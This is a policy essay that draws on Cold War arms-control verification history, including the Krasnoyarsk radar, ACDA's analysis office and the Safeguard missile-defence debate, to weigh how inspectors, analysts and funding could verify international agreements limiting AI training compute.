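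A verification system that detects fewer violations can deter cheating better if other governments respond to a larger share of the violations it detects. In a made-up example, a government gains 1 if it cheats without any response and loses 4 if there is one. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations but other governments respond to only a fifth of those, the chance of a response is 18 per cent, and the government gains 0.10 on average by cheating. If inspectors detect only half of violations but other governments respond to nine in ten of those, the chance of a response is 45 per cent, and the government loses 1.25 on average by cheating.

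Iklé became director of ACDA in 1973 and held the job when the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban. The American reaction to the suspected violations of that treaty was weak and partly self-defeating. The United States kept to the limit but did not ratify the treaty, in part because senators doubted that it could verify Soviet compliance. Ratification would have started an exchange of geological data and calibration explosion results that might have settled those doubts, although many experts thought the data would be of little use unless someone checked it independently.

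#### A radar in the wrong place

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a national defence. The radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

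The evidence was much better than in the dispute over yields, because anyone with the photographs could see where the radar was and which way it faced. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation, and the Soviets accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 the Soviet Union stopped construction and let a group of American congressmen visit. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviets agreed to dismantle it.

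Six years passed between the discovery and the admission, which fits Iklé's argument. The United States did not leave the treaty, and the Soviets conceded only under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and further arms agreements. But the United States had made clear that the radar was an obstacle to a new treaty on long-range weapons, so detection had consequences for the Soviets even without a planned response.

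The delay did little military harm because a radar takes years to build and the Soviets never finished this one. A slow response is much less useful against a violation that can be completed quickly.

#### Inspections nobody asks for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a provision that looks like an answer to Iklé, though no member has ever used it. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

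Britain suspected Russia when a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. It asked experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify the chemical but did not demand an inspection in Russia. After chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW set up teams to establish what had happened and, later, who was responsible.

A challenge inspection is risky for the accuser. Inspectors may wait up to 108 hours between reaching the country and entering the site, which gives the suspect time to clean up. Suppose the accuser is 60 per cent sure of a violation, and inspectors would find a real one half the time. There is then a 70 per cent chance that they find nothing. If they find nothing, the accuser should still think there is a 43 per cent chance of a violation, but the suspect can announce that inspectors have cleared it. The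 accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and the council can criticise it for abusing the procedure.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give a more political explanation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They say that states don't use challenge inspections against a violator protected by a great power. Either way, a right to inspect deters little if potential violators expect nobody to use it. It may still have some value as a threat, but nobody can observe the violations it prevented.

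### Anomalies in data centres

Much of the evidence about compliance with AI agreements would be indirect too. A site might use more electricity than its declared chips should need. A shipment of chips might arrive late or not at all. A cluster that supposedly answers customers' questions might have the steady traffic of a training run. Each has innocent explanations, such as a heatwave, a bankrupt reseller or a company testing new software.

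Inspectors could easily repeat the Nevada mistake with power readings. Suppose they learn from American data centres that an H100's worth of computing takes 1 kilowatt, and then measure 50 megawatts at a Chinese site. They would estimate 50,000 H100-equivalents. If the Chinese chips do half as much work per watt, the true figure is 25,000, and a site under a limit of 30,000 would look like a serious violation. Every other site with the same chips would look suspicious too, and an analyst might take this as evidence of a national programme.

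Inspectors should therefore measure the power use of a known job on each type of chip at each kind of site before they rely on power data. Someone independent has to confirm what the job was, and the measurement would have to be repeated whenever the hardware changed. It would also be sensible to apply every check to the accuser's own data centres, since doing this with nuclear tests showed that American ones looked about as much like violations as Soviet ones.

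#### Who decides

If the United States and China made a two-party agreement, each would probably judge the other's compliance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. They think a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political, and they propose a new organisation for an AI treaty with many members.

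Their 2026 proposal also tries to solve the problem of challenge inspections. The organisation would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in computing use would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to accuse another.

Governments would argue about the trigger before they knew whose site would set it off, so they would have some reason to choose a fair one. A visit would also be less insulting, especially if inspectors made some visits at random. But the proposal depends heavily on how the triggers are calibrated, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open.

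Suppose the organisation watches 500 data centres and checks each one monthly, for 6,000 readings a year. If 1 per cent of readings from compliant sites trigger an alarm, there are about 60 false alarms a year. Suppose one site conducts a forbidden 90-day training run, and each of its three readings has a 50 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. This adds 1.5 real alarms on average, so only about one alarm in 40 is real. Sending a full inspection team to investigate each alarm would waste most of the team's time and might lead everyone to ignore the alarms.

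A better plan is to start with cheaper checks after each alarm. In this table, a review of the owner's explanation and job records keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones. A visit in which inspectors rerun some of the work then keeps 90 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Step | Real alarms left in a year | False alarms left in a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
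|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 1.5 | 60 | 2% |
| Review of explanation and records | 1.35 | 3 | 31% |
| Visit with reruns | 1.2 | 0.03 | 98% |

The organisation would make only four or five visits a year on this basis. The calculation assumes that errors at the different steps are independent. If the reviewers use the same faulty power estimate as the trigger, they will confirm its errors.

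An automatic trigger also doesn't solve Iklé's problem. A government powerful enough to discourage accusers can turn inspectors away, and other governments then have to decide how to react. A cheat could also deliberately set off false alarms for a few months, until inspectors got used to them.

#### How fast

With monthly readings, an alarm might come on day 30 of a forbidden 90-day run. If the owner has a week to explain and inspectors need three more days to arrive, they get there on day 40, with 50 days of the run left. An owner with three times as many chips would have finished by then. Weekly readings would catch the shorter run in time, but they would also produce about 260 false alarms a year at the same 1 per cent rate.

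This is why it matters to settle the response in advance. Baker and colleagues describe several increasingly harsh responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by rerunning a larger sample of its work. After that it could ask for access that the agreement doesn't normally allow, such as permission for people to look at the code. In extreme cases it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

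A pause gives the verifier more time, and its cost depends on when the verifier can demand it. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 10,000 chips for a week wastes about $3.4 million of computing. If every automatic alarm led to a pause, the 60 false ones would waste about $200 million a year. If a pause came only after the review, the three remaining false alarms would waste about $10 million a year, which seems a reasonable price for being able to stop a dangerous run before it finishes.

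A government could also abuse pauses by using weak evidence to shut down a rival's best data centre just before an important release. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement through the verification equipment. That protects honest owners, but it could let protective allies veto enforcement, which the automatic trigger was meant to prevent. One compromise is to make a short pause automatic after a failed review and require a vote to extend it. An ally could then block an extension but not the first days of the pause, when inspectors would most need the chips to be off. A government that abused the rule would gain only a short delay.

 

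Some cases will stay ambiguous after all the checks. A state could also break the rules in ten small ways, each with a plausible excuse, and expect that nobody will be sure enough of any one violation to act. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability, when the evidence is incomplete. This might deter a careful cheat, but it would also punish some honest governments. They would be more likely to accept it if the penalty were mild and reversible, such as more frequent inspections for a year.

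## Keeping analysts independent and useful

An agreement depends on calculations such as how much cheating would matter and how much weight to give an alarm. Analysts need data for these calculations, and the organisations that hold the data often prefer a particular answer. Analysts also need negotiators to use their studies, which otherwise have little effect. ACDA had trouble both getting data and getting its studies used.

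### Twelve hundred studies

By 1970 ACDA had an Operations Analysis Division inside one of its bureaus. In 1977 it replaced the division with an Office of Operations Analysis that reported to the director, and in 1979 it signed a seven-year lease on a large computer. At the end of September 1982 it closed the office and gave up the computer. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the decision in *Need To Improve Management Of ACDA's Automatic Data Processing And Operations Analysis* (1983). It found that the 8 to 14 analysts had produced almost 1,200 pieces of work since 1970, about 94 a year, or one from each analyst every month or two.

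The agency cited a lack of money as one reason for the closure. The White House budget office had cut the agency's budget by 7.9 per cent, while the four largest agencies with international duties received increases. The director wanted to avoid layoffs, and closing the office spared the bureaus that worked on negotiations.

Officials who supported the closure also said that the office was inefficient, ignored what the bureaus needed and spent too much time on studies nobody had asked for. They argued that analysts in the bureaus would have to answer the bureaus' questions. Some supporters thought the work mattered less than before, because the issues of the day were largely political and policymakers had learned to distrust large computer models. They also saw no point in a tiny agency competing with the Defense Department's analysts.

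Opponents were most worried about losing a check on other departments. One official told GAO that ACDA was now at the Defense Department's "mercy". An analyst who works for a bureau chief is also unlikely to criticise the bureau's own position. Several officials thought about five analysts working together were enough to share knowledge and criticise each other's work. One bureau director warned that the bureaus would use up their analysts' time on immediate problems and later have to depend on other agencies for any comprehensive analysis.

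Some opponents suspected a political motive. They said the office's work for the Carter administration, including studies of civil defence, had offended people who now held power. ACDA denied that politics had played any part.

GAO declined to take a side. Many requests to the office had been oral, and its records did not separate the studies officials had requested from those the analysts had started themselves. Nobody had recorded how much the computer was used, so the auditors also could not judge the decisions to lease it and to give it up. Officials were divided over the office, with no clear majority. Two consultants who had evaluated the office called its analysis good and solid, if unimaginative.

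The office could have settled much of this by keeping a short log of who asked for each study, who read it and whether it changed anything. At 94 studies a year, that is about two entries a week. The log would not have measured the value of independence, since a study that stops a bad proposal may have no visible result, but it would have tested the charge that the office ignored its customers.

The savings were easier to check. ACDA told Congress it had saved more than $1.3 million in a year, but GAO could attribute only about $683,000 to the changes in analysis and computing. The largest item in dispute was $423,281 for the salaries and benefits of analysts who were still on the payroll. ACDA argued that the bureaus would otherwise have hired other people, but GAO found no advertised vacancies, and the agency already had more permanent staff than its ceiling allowed.

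The experience of the six analysts who moved to the bureaus provides some evidence on the other arguments. One left the agency, another took a year's sabbatical, one split his time between analysis and administration, and one did no operations analysis at all. The other two continued work they had begun in the old office. One of them was building a model of how well a network of seismographs could detect nuclear tests. His new bureau told the auditors that it saw little use for the model but had no other analysis for him to do. After reading a draft of the audit, the bureau said it was using the model. Moving analysts closer to their customers doesn't help much if the customers have no questions for them to answer.

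The supporters had a point about the large models, though. ACDA kept a small strategic exchange model, and its strategic weapons bureau had not needed a large one for months. The bureau placed much more value on a program that searched the records of past negotiations. One senior official said this kind of search might be "the only serious use of computers in ACDA today". As far as GAO could tell, neither the Secretary of Defense's office nor the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a comparable system, so ACDA had an advantage over the Pentagon in knowing what each side had said.

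The closure did not last. GAO (1984) reported in a follow-up that by February 1984 ACDA had set up an enlarged analysis unit in its verification bureau. The bureau's acting head had recommended something similar before the closure, when he asked to keep at least five experienced analysts. The agency probably lost more from the interruption than it saved, because restarting the large models would have taken months and some of the people who understood them had left.

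### Borrowed data

Even a healthy analysis office would have depended on the Defense Department for facts about weapons. The long waits for data, one of them over two years, had mostly ended by the late 1960s. But according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's own history, the department still gave the agency's economists only summary figures on the cost of American weapons. The economists wanted the details so they could calculate for themselves how much an arms agreement would save.

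ACDA was also legally required to coordinate arms control research across the government. The Defense Department labelled few of its studies as arms control, so ACDA often did not hear of them. By 1983 ACDA officials said they lacked the resources and the "clout" to do the job.

By then ACDA's access depended largely on personal contacts. The agency had stopped running two of its models, one of which estimated the cost of military forces, and relied on people at the Defense Department to share results from the department's versions. When one of them moved to another post, his colleagues had never heard of the arrangement. The department usually supplied the reports ACDA asked for, but sometimes removed material first and withheld some of the detailed classified data that its own analysts considered essential.

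Closer cooperation might have let ACDA manage with fewer analysts and use models the Pentagon already accepted, but GAO pointed out that it could also raise doubts about whether ACDA reached its conclusions independently. An analyst who builds a separate model can still be wrong if the data are poor, and one who borrows both the model and the data will mostly reproduce the answer of the agency that supplied them. A reasonable compromise is to share the data and keep the models separate, because the model usually contains the assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

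ACDA also struggled to show that its research helped. According to its history, outsiders kept asking how political research had affected negotiations, and the answer was difficult to establish. In 1968 Senator William Fulbright attacked a study of Soviet law based on a sentence from its summary. When the author objected, Fulbright replied that he did not have time to read the 386-page report, so he could not say whether he had been unfair.

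The uses ACDA could point to were often indirect. The IAEA drew on part of a Johns Hopkins University study when it drafted its rules for safeguarding reprocessing plants. Another Johns Hopkins study found faults in the American plan for general and complete disarmament, which was still official policy. The study strengthened ACDA's decision to concentrate on smaller measures, and critics in Congress and the press attacked the agency for it. Paying scholars to criticise the government's own proposal is one of the better signs of independence, but it is unlikely to win support from appropriations committees.

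GAO found that ACDA's spending on outside research had peaked at about $6 million in 1966. Congress authorised only about $1.5 million for 1984, less than a tenth of the peak after inflation. The agency also held back research funds until late in the year and spent some on other things, including avoiding job cuts. GAO suggested that Congress might reserve part of the budget for research.

### Five per cent or twenty-five

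The best-known public quarrel between analysts in these years was about missile defence. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptors to protect Minuteman missile silos. It reused parts of Sentinel, an earlier design for defending cities, which had drawn protests from people who didn't want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes.

The Defense Department argued that Minuteman would soon be in danger. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union might have 420 of its large SS-9 missiles, each with three accurate warheads, or 1,260 warheads against 1,000 silos. Albert Wohlstetter, the former RAND strategist, and Pentagon officials told Congress that only about 5 per cent of the silos would survive an attack. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had worked on weapons for the government, estimated that at least 25 per cent would survive.

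Much of the difference came from a few assumptions. One was whether the Soviets could see which of their missiles had failed and quickly fire others at the same targets, a tactic called reprogramming. The next table assumes that 80 per cent of missiles work. That figure and the kill probabilities are invented, but the numbers of warheads and silos come from the Pentagon.

| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Silos surviving if the Soviets replace every failure | Silos surviving if they replace none |
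|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19% |
| 85% | 15% | 26% |
| 75% | 25% | 34% |

Both witnesses' figures fit in this table without either witness having made an arithmetical mistake. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told senators that the calculations differed only in their assumptions about Soviet accuracy, silo strength and Soviet targeting. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised three presidents on weapons, thought reprogramming was feasible in principle. But a Soviet planner who wanted to be sure of success would build enough missiles to send two warheads at every silo, and so avoid the complication of reprogramming.

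Opponents of Safeguard thought the argument over survival had distracted everyone from whether the system would work. Rathjens conceded that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point, perhaps in 1974 or 1978, but said Safeguard would then do very little to help. In *York Testifies on ABM*, York (1969) likewise endorsed the president's aim of keeping the American deterrent credible.

Garwin later set out the clearest version of this objection, that Safeguard was useful only against a Soviet force of intermediate size. Enough Minutemen would survive a smaller force's attack without any defence, and a larger force would overwhelm the system. Suppose the United States needs 250 silos to survive and Safeguard can stop 100 warheads. On the assumptions at the top left of the table, the Soviets need about 330 missiles to get below 250 survivors without Safeguard, and about 370 with it. At the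 50 missiles a year that the Pentagon feared, they could build the extra 40 in about ten months. This calculation also leaves out Safeguard's radars, which were so few that the Soviets could aim at them first.

The Senate let the Safeguard missile defense system go ahead in August 1969 by one vote. By December 1971 nobody had confirmed a Soviet test of independently targeted warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* (1972) said that the threats of 1969 were receding. The Soviets did deploy such warheads later in the decade, so the Pentagon was wrong mainly about the timing.

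Wildavsky (1969) noticed in *The Politics of ABM* that the dispute had also reversed people's views on nuclear deterrence. Supporters of missile defence had usually believed in deterrence but were now questioning it, while opponents on the left had been sceptical of it but were now defending it. This is a reason to be careful when a strategic theory happens to support someone's existing view of a weapon.

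### A profession sits in judgement

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Its council agreed three days later. Rathjens and his colleagues were not members and refused to take part. A committee on professional standards investigated for about a year and a half. Its 1971 report included general guidelines for the practice of operations research, but an appendix on the missile-defence debate drew the attention, and Senator Henry Jackson had it printed in the Congressional Record. The appendix condemned the work of Rathjens and three other critics of Safeguard and approved of Wohlstetter's.

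The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) gives the fullest account of the objections. The Federation was not neutral, having campaigned against Safeguard, but the procedural facts it gives reflect badly on the Society. The council voted 8 to 5 to release the report, which nobody had refereed, and two of the eight had helped to write it. One committee member had been a Defense Department official during the debate, and Rathjens had once removed him from a position at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

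The five dissenters thought the Society should not act as a court, because it could not compel evidence, see everything relevant or judge the accused by agreed rules. Some of the data was also secret, so the committee could not always establish the facts, let alone who had misused them.

Philip Morse, a founder and first president of the Society, protested in the Boston Globe that the report seemed to leave no room for honest disagreement about assumptions and would suggest that people with access to secrets were always right. Garwin criticized both Wohlstetter and the report for "sophisticated operations research techniques applied to shakey assumptions".

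Wohlstetter's complaint still had some merit. Senators could not check the calculations themselves, and expert witnesses who make mistakes in front of them should expect correction. Rathjens admitted that he had been wrong to say Wohlstetter assumed the Soviets could replace all their failed missiles. Wohlstetter had allowed for 15 per cent of failures that they could not replace. In the top row of the table, that allowance raises the survivors from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

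Howard Margolis, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses who had written a long study of the debate, thought Rathjens had overstated his case at first. But Rathjens had publicly retreated two months before the Senate voted, which the Society's report left out. The report had 12 pages on Rathjens's dispute with Wohlstetter but did not examine whether Safeguard could protect the silos. Margolis, working alone, criticised both sides better than the committee did in its formal inquiry.

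A professional society can help by checking arithmetic, publishing both sides' inputs and showing how the answer changes when they swap assumptions. Judging the witnesses' conduct is much riskier, because it favours whoever files the complaint and chooses the question. The inquiry also gave the government something to use against expert witnesses. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the Society's Robert Machol and predicted that experts who testified to Congress would now be more careful. Some might have decided not to testify at all.

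Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, describes how Garwin, one of Nixon's advisers, came into conflict with the administration by publicly criticising missile defence and a planned supersonic airliner. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, a step governments can usually take to avoid unwelcome advice.

### Whom the scientists worked for

Histories of the Cold War have usually presented scientists such as Garwin and the Nobel prize-winning physicist Hans Bethe as a restraint on the arms race. The historian Benjamin Wilson disputes this in his book *Strange Stability* (2025). In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, he says that the scientists who advised the government on arms control also worked for weapons contractors and military research organisations, and that these interests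 shaped their advice. He says they always argued for more research into better weapons.

Wilson mainly criticizes strategic stability, the idea that neither side should be tempted to strike first. He argues that American strategists wanted to protect their missiles and bombers before the theory existed, then used it to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Wilson thinks the scientists also worked hard to make disarmament look hopeless by arguing that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would win. He points out that this argument suited the laboratories that employed them.

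Publishers Weekly called *Strange Stability* "eye-opening". When Wilson applied the book's argument to Bethe and Garwin in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, their defenders objected. The magazine then published several replies, which are listed on its *Hans Bethe* page. Garwin's son Tom called Wilson's account "false and incoherent" in the title of his reply.

The historian Barton Bernstein made the most detailed objections to Wilson's use of documents. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) writes that a presidential panel said in 1960 that there "may be valid arguments" for a missile-defence programme, but Wilson reported that there were valid arguments. Wilson also left out a 1965 panel's warning that deploying missile defences might be to the long-term disadvantage of the United States. Wilson suggests that Bethe and Garwin calculated that they could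 oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders, but Bernstein finds no direct evidence of this. He also sees no sign that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952.

Garwin's letter to every senator in July 1969 is the strongest evidence for Bernstein's side. Garwin attacked Safeguard in it and openly said he had helped develop the concepts behind the system, which someone hiding a conflict of interest would not do. But the Federation of American Scientists did not help Garwin in 1971 when it presented him as a "non-participant" in the missile-defence debate. He had sent that letter two years earlier, and in 1968 he and Bethe had published a widely read Scientific American article on the weaknesses of missile defence.

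Outsiders can't currently settle the question because Wilson's evidence on the Scientific American article comes from Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed to researchers on national-security grounds. Bernstein wants Wilson to put his copies online.

Wilson seems right that people should have known who paid the experts. His larger conclusion is harder to accept, because an argument that suits a laboratory can still be correct. Melman wanted disarmament, yet his own inspection study found that checking a declared stock of missiles was a largely unsolved problem. People had more reason to doubt the claim that nobody could verify disarmament when it came from a weapons laboratory, but they also needed to test it, as studies like Melman's did.

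Scientists with security clearances sometimes lent credibility to outsiders' work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin* recalls that officials liked to dismiss the group's calculations because its physicists had not seen classified data. They couldn't use that argument when Garwin was a co-author, since he had seen all of it. This works only as long as the government keeps renewing the insider's clearance.

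### Who would check the AI companies

Wilson has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of this kind. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026), who studies the effects of technology from outside the industry, suspects that companies can steer policy by defining words such as "safety" and "alignment", as strategists once did with "stability". He also wonders whether some warnings about future AI are partly bids for money and influence, and admits that his own call for independent evaluation is a financial argument too. He thinks people in government, universities, charities and auditing firms should have stable, ordinary jobs checking AI, as people already do for medicines, cars and food.

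A company that exaggerates the danger may attract investment or win rules that hurt its smaller rivals, and one that plays it down may avoid inspection. Knowing who pays an expert is a reason to check the work more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the expert has overstated or understated the danger.

#### Governments' own institutes

A government institute's purpose can change quickly, which makes it a riskier home for the analysts than it first appears. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That task may be sensible for some agency, but it would fit poorly with judging, on behalf of a treaty, whether American companies were breaking international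 rules.

A new administration can also close such an office, as ACDA's directors closed theirs. A treaty could make this harder by requiring each side to keep a certain number of analysts and report the number every year. Such a clause would be unusual, but a government that stops funding its own verification work weakens the agreement almost as much as one that turns inspectors away.

#### Staff

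The number of analysts depends mostly on false alarms. The organisation that took monthly readings from 500 data centres had about 60 false alarms a year, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If each review takes two analysts one week, three analysts can do all of them. At a rate of 5 per cent, it would have 300 false alarms a year and need about 14 analysts, as many as ACDA's office had at its largest. It would need more analysts to visit sites or improve methods.

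Keeping analysts would be difficult because the leading AI developers pay several times as much. Analysts who expect to join a developer in two years have a reason not to annoy it. A waiting period before they can move would help, but it would also put off some good applicants. ACDA's critical mass of about five is a useful minimum for a different reason. If a body had only one expert on each type of chip, nobody there could tell when that expert was wrong.

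Analysts should choose some of their own studies, because inspectors who are busy with this month's alarms are unlikely to notice that a new training method has made their threshold obsolete. But ACDA's bureaus resented studies that nobody had requested. GAO listed one option that addresses both problems, a central office with management controls to ensure that a proper share of its work serves the bureaus' immediate needs.

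#### Data

Developers know far more about their chips, models and methods than any outsider, as the Pentagon did about missiles. Most evaluators currently get access because a company agrees to it. The non-profit METR, which tests what AI models can do, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, because the company had shared confidential information with METR. METR was right to disclose this, but readers can't know what an evaluator in that position would have written without the condition.

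An agreement would need to give the analysts a right to receive specified kinds of data by set deadlines. After a wait as long as ACDA's two years, the data would be too out of date to use. The company could still delete trade secrets from a report before publication, if a neutral person who had read the original confirmed that the deletions did not alter the findings. This person would do roughly what Garwin did for the Union of Concerned Scientists, but with a formal right of access that the company could not withdraw.

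#### Money

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator has leverage over it. Suppose an evaluator has five clients, each paying $2 million a year, and expects to lose any client it criticizes. It would then expect one honest, critical report to cost it a fifth of its income. Evaluators who refuse payment avoid this problem but still need the company's permission for access.

Funding the verification body with a levy on chips would keep its income from depending on its findings. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips, so a levy of a dollar a year on each would raise about $20 million. If a chip-hour costs $2, that is the price of half an hour's use per chip. The money would pay 150 to 250 inspectors at the rates that Uppsala University gives, or 7 to 40 senior engineers at what the leading developers pay, so the body would have to rely mostly on people who joined for reasons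 other than pay. A lottery could decide which evaluator goes to which company.

The companies would ultimately pay the levy, and they could lobby governments to reduce it. The body should also have to spend a fixed share of its budget on research and field trials, since ACDA took money from its research budget when jobs were at risk.

#### Two sets of analysts

In a two-party agreement, the United States and China would each have their own analysts, and the two teams would often disagree. If American analysts concluded that a Chinese site had done 10²⁶ operations and Chinese analysts said 10²⁵, the two governments could waste months accusing each other of bad faith. The analysts could instead exchange their inputs, such as the number of chips, the speed of each and the hours in use, and each team could run the other's inputs through its own model. If each model then reproduced the other team's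 estimate, the disagreement would come from the inputs, and inspectors could measure the one that mattered most. Senators in 1969 would have learned more from such an exchange than from watching two experts defend 5 and 25 per cent.
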